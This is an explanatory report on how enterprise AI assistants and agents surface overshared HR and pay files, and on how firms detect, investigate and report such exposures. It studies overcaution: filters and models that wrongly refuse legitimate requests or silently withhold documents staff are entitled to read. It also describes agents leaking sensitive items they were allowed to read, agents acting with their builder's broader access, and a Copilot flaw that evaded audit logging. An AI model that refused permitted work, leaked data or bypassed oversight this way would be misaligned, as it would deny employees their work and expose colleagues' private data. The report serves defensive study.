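File permissions are simplest to enforce in Gemini, because Google runs both the assistant and the file storage. Google doesn't state how long a removed permission takes to take effect in Gemini. The delay is probably short, and a company can measure it with a harmless test file.

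Amazon's workplace assistant, Quick, combines the two designs. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, it narrows the search with a copied list of permissions, then checks the remaining documents against current permissions. This looks like the best arrangement for pay files. For SharePoint, however, document-level control is optional, and without it anyone allowed to use the collection could presumably get answers from any document in it.

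### What the vendors tell customers to do

To keep Gemini away from HR and financial files, Google recommends labels and a restriction that stops people from downloading, printing or copying a file. Gemini can't use the file for anyone the restriction applies to, even if the owner has shared it with them. They can still open and read it, as with view-only encryption in Microsoft 365. According to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*, Gemini also can't use messages in an inbox that a colleague has delegated to the user, so someone with delegated access to the chief executive's inbox can't reach those emails through Gemini.

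Unlike Microsoft's policy for Copilot, Google's data loss prevention rules for Gemini can scan the contents of the files Gemini finds as well as the user's question. A rule against national identity numbers can therefore block an unlabelled pay file that contains them. Google warns that the rules don't restrict Drive access for products such as Gemini Enterprise or Gemini in Chrome.

Administrators can also stop Gemini in Workspace from searching Drive, Gmail, Chat or Calendar, for everyone or for one department. According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, the change can take 48 hours, and employees can still ask about a file they name or have open. Switching off Drive to hide one folder would block far too many useful answers, so labels are the better tool. In August, Google (2026) opened a public test of automatic labelling that no longer needs administrators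 to label training examples first.

Google's *File exposure report* shows how often employees share files with everyone in the company, but only over the past 180 days. It also lists the most viewed shared files. A folder shared with everyone two years ago and never visited would probably not appear in either the sharing figures or the list.

Glean advises administrators to scan one system for sensitive files that the whole company can open, putting HR and finance first. They can then hide those files in Glean while someone corrects the original permissions, which Glean doesn't change. For layoff plans, Glean's *Guide to sensitive findings* suggests searching for project code names together with personal identifiers, because a search for "salary" produces too many false alarms.

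These scans cover only what Glean has indexed. Glean's *Manage reports* excludes data that Glean fetches live, such as Slack messages searched that way. Live search avoids the problem of outdated copies of permissions, but it provides no central index to scan for mistakes.

Slack's enterprise search is off by default for most organisations, but Slack says it may come on automatically if a company already uses the Google Drive or SharePoint app. Each employee still has to connect their own account. An administrator can remove an outside source from AI answers but keep it in ordinary search. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists* explains how to exclude a single channel or document on the Enterprise+ plan.

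OpenAI's advice is about which apps a company allows. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that Enterprise and Edu administrators can control apps by role, while Business administrators switch each app on or off for the whole workspace. Apps are on by default on the Business plan, according to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*. Staff at a small firm could therefore be searching its files through ChatGPT before anyone has reviewed the permissions.

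| Assistant | How it checks access | Delay after a permission is removed | What an administrator can exclude | Help with finding overshared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Workspace | Google's own permissions | No published figure | Services, labelled files, files with matching contents | Sharing report, on some editions |
| Glean | Copied list, checked at each question | Defaults from about an hour to three days, without guarantee | Sites, folders, labelled files, single documents | Scans of indexed content |
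| Slack | Live, through the user's account | Next question | Outside sources, channels, canvases, lists | Records of AI use, which don't map permissions |
| ChatGPT | Live through the user's account, or a synced index | No published figure for the index | Apps, and roles on some plans | Mainly the connected system's own reports |
| Claude, for Slack data | Live check by Slack | Next question | Data and tools, in Slack | Slack's records of what Claude accessed |

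At a firm that uses Glean, the administrator should hide the pay file in Glean before restricting access to the folder in SharePoint, because hiding takes effect at once and the permission change may not.

### One question to several systems

OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes an employee preparing for a client call with a briefing drawn from Slack messages, emails, notes in Google Docs and customer support tickets. An employee could piece together a redundancy plan in the same way.

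Suppose the invented firm has restricted access in SharePoint to its plan for the Leeds support team. A planner has mentioned the April date in an open Slack channel, the cost estimate is in a Google Drive folder that all staff can read, and someone has filed a ticket for IT to prepare for 14 leavers. Different people set the permissions in each place, perhaps sensibly given what they knew. An employee who asks the assistant what is happening to Leeds in April could learn the substance of the plan without having access to it, and a review of SharePoint would find nothing wrong.

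Each connected system may also hold a copy of a pay file. Glean advises customers who trust their HR system to look instead at places where people share more freely, such as Slack, Teams, Google Drive and the project tracker Jira.

Sharing in one system can widen access in another. A Drive file that anyone in the company can open by link normally appears in an employee's Glean results only if she has opened it or its owner has made it searchable. But if someone posts the link in a Slack channel, Glean can show the file to every member of the channel, according to Glean's *Permissions*. Copilot can use a file linked in a Teams channel only for members who click the link. In a channel of 800 people, one post could make a file findable for all 800 through Glean, but for perhaps a dozen through Copilot. Customers can turn off Glean's use of links posted in channels, and a company with large channels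 probably should.

### Agents that use their maker's access

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. An employee can often build one by writing instructions and choosing its sources, then share it with colleagues. John cites Microsoft's figure that more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with tools that need little or no programming. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents can reach confidential files.

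Suppose an HR officer builds an agent to answer questions about the pay review, connects it to the HR library with her own account, and shares it with all staff. An employee in customer support asks it what pay rises their teammates are getting. If the agent reads the library with the officer's permissions, it can answer from a spreadsheet the employee isn't allowed to open.

Copilot's delegated access would have prevented this. The agent gives its users access to the file that they don't have in SharePoint. The file's permissions can be correct, with only 12 readers, so a scan for overshared files won't reveal the problem.

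The remedy is to make each agent run with the permissions of the person using it. Glean does this "regardless of who created or published the agent". Where a product offers a choice of account for each connection, the connection should require every user to sign in. Administrators should block connections that reuse the agent maker's sign-in, at least for HR and finance.

Settings for an assistant's ordinary answers may not apply to agents. OpenAI gives its Workspace Agents separate safety settings, though workspace policies still apply. In Google's Workspace Studio, where employees build automated flows, Gemini can use "Workspace content a user can access", and administrators can switch that source off. It is unclear from that wording whose access applies when one employee's flow produces something for another. A company can test any of these products with a harmless file that only the person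 who built the agent or flow can open. If a colleague gets an answer drawn from that file, the product is using the builder's access.

Scheduled agents are harder to control because they run without anyone asking a question. An agent that posts a staffing summary to a channel every Monday must read documents through some account, presumably that of the person who set it up, and everyone in the channel can then see information that account has access to. Glean tells companies to control who can create and publish such agents and which actions the agents can take.

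Training a model on company documents can have the same effect, even without search. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the example of an employee outside HR who learns HR's pay policies by asking a model trained on them. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, propose that a company give such a model only to people who can open every document used to train it.

That rule forces a choice between more documents and more users. If 12 people can all read 10,000 documents and 5,000 people can all read 2,000, the company could train a well-informed model for HR or a more general one for everybody. One method that Bhatt and colleagues describe favours the option with the most pairs of people and documents:

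12 × 10,000 = 120,000

5,000 × 2,000 = 10,000,000

It would choose the general model. Microsoft uses an early version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on company data. But the pay spreadsheet in the open folder would qualify as training material for all 5,000 employees, and closing the folder later wouldn't remove the salaries from a model already trained on them.

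### Long tasks and the documents they leave behind

Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork in March 2026. It turns a request into a plan, asks the user for approval, and then works across Outlook, Teams, Excel and other programs. In early demonstrations, it compiled research and prepared complete sets of meeting papers. eWeek reported that Cowork can draw on the user's emails, chats and files, and that the usual permissions and audit logs apply.

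Cowork therefore shouldn't give anyone new access, but a long task probably involves many more searches than a person would make. Suppose that each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing up an overshared pay file, an invented figure, and that a task needs 40 searches. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one search finds the file is about 4 percent:

1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.039

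Requiring a person to approve an agent's task may not prevent it from using overshared files. A manager who agrees to "compile staffing costs and draft a presentation" hasn't seen which files the agent will use. Glean likewise asks for confirmation before an agent changes something in its web app, but not before the agent searches.

The agent may then put what it found into a new document with a different audience. If the manager saves the presentation on a project site open to all staff, everyone can read the salaries in it. No source describes such a leak through Cowork. The risk is inferred from how the product works, and people already cause the same kind of leak by copying and pasting.

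Glean does document a case in which an answer can reveal information from files the reader isn't allowed to open. When someone shares a conversation, every recipient can read the answer, but sees citations only for the sources they have permission to open. In a team chat, the full text of a document that Glean retrieved for one participant stays in the history, where others can ask about it. If a head of HR consults the pay file in a team chat, colleagues who can't open the file could therefore learn what it says about salaries.

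Some saved summaries could presumably also outlast the messages they are based on. Slack deletes a stored recap when its source messages are deleted, whether under a retention policy or otherwise. But an automated workflow can post a summary of a public channel as a message or save it in a canvas, Slack's shared document, and Slack then keeps that summary under the company's normal retention settings.

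Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant check everyone who will receive the output, as well as the person who asked for it. If the manager is writing to 30 people, the assistant could use only material that all 30 may read. Glean has a similar feature, Public Mode, which uses only broadly shared content for answers that a whole Slack channel can see. The drawback is that a manager with good reason to summarise a restricted file for her team would have to do it herself.

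Checking the recipients wouldn't protect the pay spreadsheet while its folder is open to all staff, since every recipient would pass the check. The check is also hard to apply to a saved document, because people may join the site later or forward the file. By default, it is safer for an agent to save its work where only the person who asked for it can open it, and to list the files it used so that she can check them before sharing anything.

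## Detecting and handling an exposure

A company may first hear of an exposure from the person who saw the document. Suppose an employee in customer support asks Copilot how pay rises work this year, gets an answer listing her colleagues' salaries, and shows it to her manager. The manager should tell whoever handles security incidents and, if the firm has one, the data protection officer. Forwarding the answer to the team to ask who else has seen it would expose the salaries to more people.

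### Closing access without losing the evidence

The first step is to restrict access to the file, because 4,988 people who shouldn't read it still can. But the folder's permissions are evidence of who had access, and removing the all-staff group destroys some of that evidence. Restricted Access Control avoids this by leaving the old permissions in place. If the firm hasn't enabled it, an administrator can save a copy of the folder's permissions before removing the group.

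Someone should also save the employee's question, Copilot's answer and the cited sources before she deletes the conversation, and suspend any rule that would delete the relevant audit records. The citations may show that the salaries came from a copy on another site. If the file's permissions are correct, an agent running under its maker's account may have supplied the answer, and the administrator should switch off that agent.

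### What Copilot's audit records contain

If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft 365 creates a record when someone uses Copilot. Microsoft's documentation lists the fields in these records, which are more useful for some of an investigator's questions than for others.

| What the investigator wants to know | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when and in which app | All three |
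| Which files Copilot accessed | Name, address and sensitivity label |
| Whether a policy blocked a file | The policy's details |
| What the employee asked and what Copilot answered | Only an ID number for each message |
| Whether she read, copied or passed on the answer | Nothing |

An investigator can therefore tell from a record that Copilot read the pay spreadsheet for this employee at 9.52, but not whether she had asked about pay rises or a named colleague, or whether the answer included any salaries. According to Microsoft, investigators can read the text of the prompt and answer in Purview's activity explorer if they have the right permissions and the company has enabled the necessary policies. Otherwise they need eDiscovery.

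Administrators can search the records by user or by file, folder or site. To filter by the files Copilot accessed, they have to export the results to a spreadsheet, according to a Microsoft training course. Records for other companies' AI apps cost extra, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days.

The records have also had gaps. In February 2024, Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024) announced that records of Copilot use in meetings would include a link to the recording from the following month. A more serious gap became public in August 2025, when Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, reported a flaw that let people get information from files through Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log. Korman published it because Microsoft had fixed the flaw but would not tell customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft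 Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. The OECD incident database entry *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) points out that customers therefore did not know their logs might be incomplete. If a folder was overshared before that August, an audit log search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nobody read it through Copilot.

According to an undated Microsoft training page, audit records omit the device used, and auditing doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. These limits may no longer apply, because the page is out of date on at least one other point. A company should test the Teams limit by asking Copilot in Teams about a harmless file with transcripts off, then looking for the record.

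### Tracing readers and copies

All 5,000 employees could read the spreadsheet, but far fewer will have done so. Suppose Copilot's records show that it accessed the file for 31 people, SharePoint's own records show that 9 people opened it directly, and 4 people appear in both:

31 + 9 − 4 = 36

If 6 of the 36 are HR staff who need the file, the firm has 30 people to ask about. The number of unintended readers could be lower, because Copilot may have accessed the spreadsheet without putting a salary in its answer. It could also be higher, because readers may have told others, and the records may not go back to the start of the exposure.

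Closing the folder doesn't remove copies that people have downloaded, emailed or pasted into chats. Copilot's records help a little, since they show whether Copilot read, created or modified each file. If Copilot read the pay spreadsheet and created a presentation for the same person minutes later, investigators should check the presentation. They should also check meeting summaries and shared Copilot conversations. After saving what the investigation needs, they can ask each reader to delete any copies and confirm the deletion in writing.

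### When it counts as a personal data breach

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that the rules cover internal incidents as well as outside attacks. One of its examples is personal data sent by accident to the wrong department.

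If HR data reaches a colleague who isn't authorised to see it, that is normally a breach. The company must record the breach, with its causes, effects and remedy, even if nobody outside HR hears about it. It must also notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

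A company becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The employee showed her manager the salaries at 10 a.m. on Monday, and the EDPB regards an organisation as aware once someone gives it clear evidence of a disclosure. It is therefore safest to count the 72 hours from then, which makes the deadline 10 a.m. on Thursday. If she had only said that she might have seen something odd, the firm could have investigated briefly before the 72 hours began. The firm couldn't safely postpone the deadline by leaving her report unread for a week, because a regulator could treat the delay as a failure to notify, which can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

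The company then has to judge the risk. The EDPB lets it consider whether it can trust the recipient to delete the data and take no further action. This lowers the risk, but the breach still happened. Applied to the invented firm, the guidelines would probably lead to results like these:

| What happened | Likely duties |
|---|---|
| One employee saw a few salaries, reported it and kept no copy | Record it, with reasons for not notifying |
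| Thirty employees saw the whole pay list and some passed it on | Notify the regulator, and consider whether the risk is high enough to require telling staff |
| Colleagues' medical details circulated in a department | Notify the regulator and probably tell the people concerned |
| Staff saw a reorganisation plan that identifies nobody | None under these rules, though other laws may apply |

A plan can identify people without naming them. "Close the Leeds payroll desk" is personal data if one person works there.

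The right response is less clear when a scan finds an open HR folder but no sign that anyone read it. Under the wording of the definition, an open folder without disclosure or access could be a security failure but not a breach. Employers in Ireland have nevertheless notified the regulator about such folders. The Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Data Breach Notification* describes an employer that accidentally moved an HR folder to a common internal drive. The Commission also describes a company that stored a legal submission about a dismissed employee where all staff could open it. The EDPB advises companies to notify when in doubt. Before scanning thousands of sites, a firm should agree who will assess the findings, because one scan could find forty such folders in an afternoon.

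The EU may soon loosen its notification rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a position that would require companies to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so companies should keep working to the 72-hour deadline.

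If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people whose data it exposed, without undue delay. The message has to describe in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what the company is doing and whom to contact. The EDPB wants it sent separately, not as part of a newsletter. Telling people won't undo the exposure, but they may prefer to hear from their employer, rather than from colleagues, that others have seen their salary. It would be a mistake to repeat the salaries in the message.

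The firm can then fix the cause by permanently removing the all-staff group from the folder. It should also look for other folders shared the same way and check that an ordinary account can't open them.

### Is "the system permitted it" an answer?

When Copilot summarised confidential emails in early 2026, Microsoft said in its defence that nobody had seen anything they weren't already authorised to see. In that sense, the customer support employee was authorised to read the pay spreadsheet, since her account had permission to open it, and Copilot worked as designed.

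The fact that the system permitted access doesn't settle the matter under the GDPR, which covers accidental disclosure as well as break-ins. If staff could open files they shouldn't see, the company set the permissions wrongly. The Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Disclosure / Unauthorised Disclosure* describes a company that put files with sensitive information about an employee on a drive open to all staff because they were too large to email. The regulator did not accept the file size as a justification, even if the files were there only for a very short time.

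The answer is much better when it comes from the employee. She used the account and assistant her employer gave her, and could not have known that HR had shared the folder by mistake.

### The employee who asked

The firm should thank an employee who reports an exposure and ask her not to share the document. The request should cover only the document, not discussion of pay in general, because some countries protect employees' right to discuss their pay. If the firm calls her to a disciplinary meeting, the next person who sees a salary list will probably not report it, and the firm will lose its easiest way of finding open files.

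Someone who asks Copilot for the salaries of six named colleagues, opens the spreadsheet and sends it to a friend is in a different position. The open folder made this possible but doesn't excuse it, particularly if the firm has a clear rule against looking up colleagues' records. Most cases will fall between the two. An employee might ask an innocent question, see a list of salaries, and then ask what her manager earns. The second question doesn't reflect well on her, but many people would ask it, and a conversation seems more proportionate than dismissal.

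Investigators can't distinguish these cases from the file names in the audit record. They need to read the prompts, check what the person did afterwards and ask for an explanation, because a manager who asks about named people's pay may be preparing a budget. They should read only the conversations that involve the exposed file.

### Prompts flagged by software

Microsoft also offers a tool for detecting risky use of AI. It covers both unintentional and intentional activity, according to IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview*, so an employee whose activity is flagged may not have meant to do anything wrong.

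Even a fairly accurate tool would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose the firm's employees enter 50,000 prompts a day, 5 of them real attempts to find colleagues' pay. If the tool catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it produces about 50 false alarms, and the share of flags that are justified is:

5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 0.09

Staff may reasonably object that monitoring their prompts is surveillance. People ask assistants about illnesses, grievances and how to word a resignation letter, and a reviewer would see some of that. The EDPB notes that logs may themselves be personal data about the person whose activity they record. Logs can also leak, and a collection of flagged prompts could itself become an overshared HR file. Ward Hadaway, a law firm, describes how H&M kept notes on employees' family problems and religious beliefs on a network drive. The notes came to light when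 a configuration error briefly opened them to the company network, and H&M was fined for the surveillance.

Checking who uses sensitive files is less intrusive than reading what staff ask the assistant. The firm could regularly check the audit records for use of its pay files by anyone other than the 12 people who need them. This is still monitoring, and the firm should tell staff about it, but nobody has to read a prompt unless the records show that someone outside that group has used a pay file.

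### Should detection come first?

Bargury's Whac-a-Mole comparison implies that companies should put detection first. People Matters reports that he thinks they should assume agents will find sensitive data. He also recommends several layers of defence, so his advice is compatible with restricting access to pay files. But his emphasis differs from that of Microsoft's 2026 guide, which puts correcting access first.

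For pay files, Microsoft has the better argument, because closing the folder beforehand prevents employees from getting salaries through Copilot at all. If three employees a week get them and the firm checks its records every Friday, about three people will have seen salaries before the firm finds out.

Data loss prevention tools also often seem to detect leaks late. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 433 IT professionals, reported in IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, only 16 percent of reported detections were blocked before the data left. The survey is only loosely comparable because it covered data leaving companies, not staff seeing internal files. A vendor of such tools also collaborated on it. Gartner analyst Andrew Bales recommends adding restrictions closer to the data, for example in SharePoint.

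Bargury's case is stronger for exposures that no permission review would find, such as an agent using its maker's account, or a redundancy plan that someone pieces together from three harmless documents. Bruno Kurtic, chief executive of Bedrock Data, argues in Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) that watching agents also shows a security team which data to clean up first. Kurtic sells the monitoring, as Bargury does, but a pay file that has already appeared in someone's answer should clearly be fixed first.

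A company should restrict access to the HR, finance and legal files it knows are exposed, and use detection to find the ones it missed. Detection works only if somebody looks at the results, and most organisations in Syskit's survey didn't actively review their logs. If they relied mainly on detection, they would discover an open pay folder much as the invented firm did, when an employee mentioned it.

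## Whether the assistant could judge for itself what to show

The restructuring file in the TikTok sketch has "Don't Share" in its title. A colleague who came across it would probably hesitate, and might warn HR that other staff could open it, but Copilot checks only permissions and blocking policies.

A language model can read the words "Don't Share", so a vendor could build an assistant that withholds files that the user was never meant to see. This is attractive because the other remedies mostly depend on someone first finding the bad permission or labelling the file. But it would mean relying on the model's guess about who should read each file.

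### Need-to-know and contextual integrity

The assistant could apply a need-to-know standard, which ties access to a person's task as well as to who she is. NIST's *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as a decision by an authorised holder of official information that someone requires it to carry out official duties. A payroll officer needs colleagues' salaries to run the payroll, but her account also lets her open the same file to look up what an old friend earns, which she doesn't need to know.

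Another standard is contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Researchers who test AI systems usually describe a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. According to *The danger of contextual integrity*, the theory is now one of the leading theories of privacy, if not the leading one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

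Both standards often lead to the same result as the permissions. When the payroll officer asks for this month's salaries, her account can open the file, she needs it for her task, and staff expect payroll to have their figures. The results differ when the employee in customer support asks how pay rises work. She can open the "Pay review" folder, but she doesn't need her colleagues' salaries, and they didn't expect her to see them.

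The two standards can also lead to different decisions. If the same employee reads the company's published board minutes out of curiosity, she has no need to know what they contain, but she breaks no norm. An assistant that applied need-to-know strictly would refuse her much of the intranet. Contextual integrity therefore suits an office better, but the assistant would have to apply norms that most companies have never written down.

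### When the model has the rules

An easier test is whether a model obeys explicit access rules. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested this on seven models in a simulated company of 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained a question, the record of the employee it concerned, five other employees' records, and two rules. The rules let employees see all their own data, and someone else's only if they worked in HR or supervised that person. The model had to give either the requested fact or a fixed refusal.

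The researchers asked 3,500 questions in each of three rounds. Grok-2 did best, with 80.5 percent correct overall, but it handled 95.5 percent of requests from authorised people correctly and only 65.5 percent of those from unauthorised people. Llama 3.3 scored 97.5 and 24.1 percent on the same two measures, so it mostly answered whoever asked. GPT-4o got only 59 percent right when supervisors asked about their own staff, which they were allowed to do.

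In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer small models, and GPT-5 nano got 74.7 percent right. Extra training on correct answers raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 55 to 77 percent but lowered its score on a general reasoning test by 9.3 points. They also proved that no training can stop people from guessing some sensitive information. If job titles strongly predict salaries, anyone who knows a colleague's title can make a good guess at her pay, even if the assistant reveals nothing about it.

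Today's largest models would probably do much better on two simple rules, but GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted in OrgAccess, a benchmark cited in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025). The paper also compares prompting, separate checking steps and extra training as ways to enforce access rules, and finds that models still wrongly grant access and refuse too often.

But even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could protect the "Pay review" folder. The simulated company's rules were correct, and the models only had to follow them. At the invented firm, the rule on record lets all 5,000 employees read the pay spreadsheet, so a model that followed it would show them the salaries.

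### Filtering by role

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) used a language model to filter both questions and answers by the user's role. They described each role to the model in ordinary language, so a company could change a role by editing a sentence.

Company documents are hard to obtain for research, so they used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each type of character may use only certain spells. They wrote 389 queries, of which the system should block 261 and allow 128. With its best model, ARBITER made the right decision on 85 percent of them and had an F1 score of 89 percent. The F1 score combines precision, here the share of refusals that were right (87 percent), with recall, the share of forbidden queries that the system refused (91 percent):

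2 × 0.87 × 0.91 / (0.87 + 0.91) ≈ 0.89

These figures imply that the system wrongly answered about 24 of the 261 forbidden queries and wrongly refused about 35 of the 128 legitimate ones, which is more than a quarter. The F1 score obscures this high rate of wrong refusals. Even a filter that refused every query would score 80 percent on this test, because two-thirds of the queries deserved a refusal.

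An ordinary filter that matched roles to tags on each spell did better, with 91 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 93 percent. Some of the filter's errors occurred because the model had already learned about the game and answered without the document. The model wouldn't have learned the salaries at the invented firm, so the filter's advantage would probably be larger there, provided the tags were right.

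### What 1,500 errors a day would cost

Suppose the firm's 5,000 employees each ask two questions a day and a filter judges each one. At 85 percent accuracy, it makes 1,500 errors:

10,000 × 0.15 = 1,500

The harm from an error depends on whether the assistant wrongly refuses a file or wrongly discloses one. If each wrong refusal makes an employee spend five minutes looking elsewhere, 1,500 a day lose the firm 125 hours. Staff may also stop trusting the assistant, or take their files to one the firm doesn't control. A wrong disclosure may do no harm if the file is a cleaning contract. If it is the pay list, the firm can't make people forget what they saw, and may have to notify a regulator.

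The 85 percent figure also depends on how many questions deserve a refusal. That was two-thirds in ARBITER's test, but in a real office it is probably a tiny share. Suppose it is 100 of the 10,000. If the filter wrongly answers 9 percent of forbidden questions and wrongly refuses 28 percent of legitimate ones, as ARBITER did, the firm gets:

100 × 0.09 = 9 wrong disclosures

9,900 × 0.28 = 2,772 wrong refusals

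The same filter is now right only 72 percent of the time. If all 100 forbidden questions would otherwise have brought up an overshared file, it prevents 91 disclosures a day, but it wrongly refuses about 30 questions for each disclosure it prevents. That many wrong refusals might be worthwhile to protect salaries, but hardly to protect supplier contracts.

If the filter works on top of permissions, it can only hold back files that the employee could already open, so the nine disclosures would have happened without it. If the firm used it instead of permissions, all nine could be new leaks, and there would be more than 2,000 of them in a working year.

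### When the model has to guess the readers

To catch a mistaken permission, a model has to work out who should read a document without trusting the list of who can. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They created 105 documents for an imaginary clinic, including medical, billing and HR records, and 24 people who might request them. A human decided which roles should have access to each document. For records about a particular person, a need-to-know rule also required the requester to be assigned to that person, so a doctor could read her own patients' charts but not everyone's.

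The researchers then had six models, one of them in two settings, choose the sensitivity level and permitted roles for each document, while ordinary software enforced their choices. The models chose the same sensitivity level as the human on 78 to 86 percent of documents, and on all or nearly all employment records. They chose the same list of permitted roles on only 23 to 80 percent of documents.

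Across all 2,520 combinations of person and document, the models' lists led to between 9 and 64 wrong releases and between 26 and 100 wrong refusals. GPT-5.4 had the fewest wrong releases and the most wrong refusals. It refused access in 100 of the 259 combinations that the human had allowed, or 39 percent.

The models' decisions were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the same request five times, between 13 and 124 of the access decisions changed, depending on the model. Taking a majority vote across the five runs didn't reliably help. With Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrong releases, more than any single run.

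A single person wrote the correct answers, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable differences of opinion. Such differences can't explain why a model gives two different answers to the same request. Thornton and colleagues argue that the problem is missing information, because a document's contents don't determine who should read it. This seems right for a model that is given one document at a time. A workplace assistant could have more information, such as which team the employee belongs to and that only 12 people can open the other pay reviews. It might therefore guess more accurately than these models did, but the study didn't test that.

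### Agents that decide what to pass on

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study with several Microsoft co-authors, tested a related judgement. An agent had to write to someone using files that its user was allowed to read but that contained information the recipient shouldn't learn. The researchers built 125 simulated office cases. In a typical case, the agent found four items the recipient needed and four they shouldn't get. The researchers tested nine models, and also tried giving GPT-5 additional privacy instructions.

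| Model and instructions | Sensitive items passed on | Cases with at least one leak | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11% | 28% | 93% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 9% | 21% | 81% |
| GPT-5, told to consider who is writing to whom | 9% | 22% | 85% |
| Grok-3 | 27% | 51% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 16% | 53% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Asking GPT-5 to think about the roles of sender and recipient prevented about as many leaks as a general warning did and preserved more useful content, but more than a fifth of the cases still contained a leak. The share of cases with a leak nearly doubled when users told GPT-5 which sources to consult without checking them for sensitive material, as employees routinely do.

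*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across programs such as Gmail, Google Docs and Slack. In one task, an HR employee asks an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check and passes details to the hiring manager, who didn't need them. Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 32.5 percent of tasks when run in the Claude Code framework, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4 percent when run in Google's framework. Running each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

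These rates are far higher than should be expected in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Goel and Gurevych (2026) warn in *Capable but Careless* that the rates from their own similar benchmark don't estimate real-world harm, and that judgements about appropriate sharing vary between organisations.

All the agents completed between 94 and 99 percent of their tasks, and Claude Opus 5, which leaked the least, completed 97 percent. Discretion therefore needn't reduce usefulness as much as it did for DeepSeek-R1, although finishing a task is a looser measure than passing on every needed fact. The agents leaked credit-card details in 17 percent of instances and personal preferences in 85 percent, so they were better at protecting information that looks secret anywhere than information that is private only because of its setting. This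 suggests they would protect reorganisation plans poorly, since these may contain nothing more distinctive than a team name and a date.

### Checking everyone who will receive the output

Participant-aware access control, proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, checks the permissions of everyone who will receive an output, so it handles the background check without relying on the model's judgment. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The system checks both people's permissions before it gives the model any document. If Bob can't open a document, the assistant must leave it out or, where Alice reviews the draft, get her explicit consent to use it. When several people edit a shared document with the assistant's help, the check covers everyone who can read that document.

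If the hiring manager can't open the background check, this rule keeps it out of the email every time, however the employee words her request. An administrator can also explain the decision by pointing to the list of permitted readers. A model's judgement could change with the wording of the request, and an administrator couldn't explain it by pointing to a list.

The rule can also block a flow of information that contextual integrity allows. For example, if an HR officer wants to tell an employee about her own pay rise, but the details are in a spreadsheet the employee can't open, the officer would have to approve the use of the spreadsheet.

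The rule can't detect a mistaken permission, because permissions are the only evidence it uses. For the pay spreadsheet, it checks the recipients against a list of 5,000 permitted readers and finds them all there. The result would be the same if the firm had deliberately published everyone's salary. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and say that companies must detect and correct such mistakes. Doing so requires other evidence, such as the file's title, its contents, or who can open similar files.

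### Holding a file back or reporting it

A language model can weigh that kind of evidence, which is the main reason to use it as an extra check. *LLMAC* (2026), which proposes an access-control framework based on a language model, points out that people who control access to their own files may accidentally give access to unauthorised users. A model that recognised the salary list could keep it from the employee in customer support, even though nobody had noticed that the folder was open. If the model could only withhold files, its mistakes wouldn't give anyone new access.

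An assistant that judged for itself what to show would sometimes hide documents that staff are entitled to read. If an employee asks about redundancy terms, a cautious assistant could withhold the published policy because it resembles a confidential plan. If the assistant doesn't mention the omission, she may rely on an answer drawn from an outdated policy. Document titles are also a weak guide to what is confidential. "Don't Share" might mean "don't send this outside the company", or date from a week before HR announced the plan to everyone.

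Unpredictable refusals would also be hard to defend. If two colleagues in the same job ask the same question and only one gets the policy, an administrator can't point to a rule that explains the difference. She could ask the model to explain its decision, but the result might be different the next time. A record of every withheld file would help her investigate complaints, though someone would have to review it.

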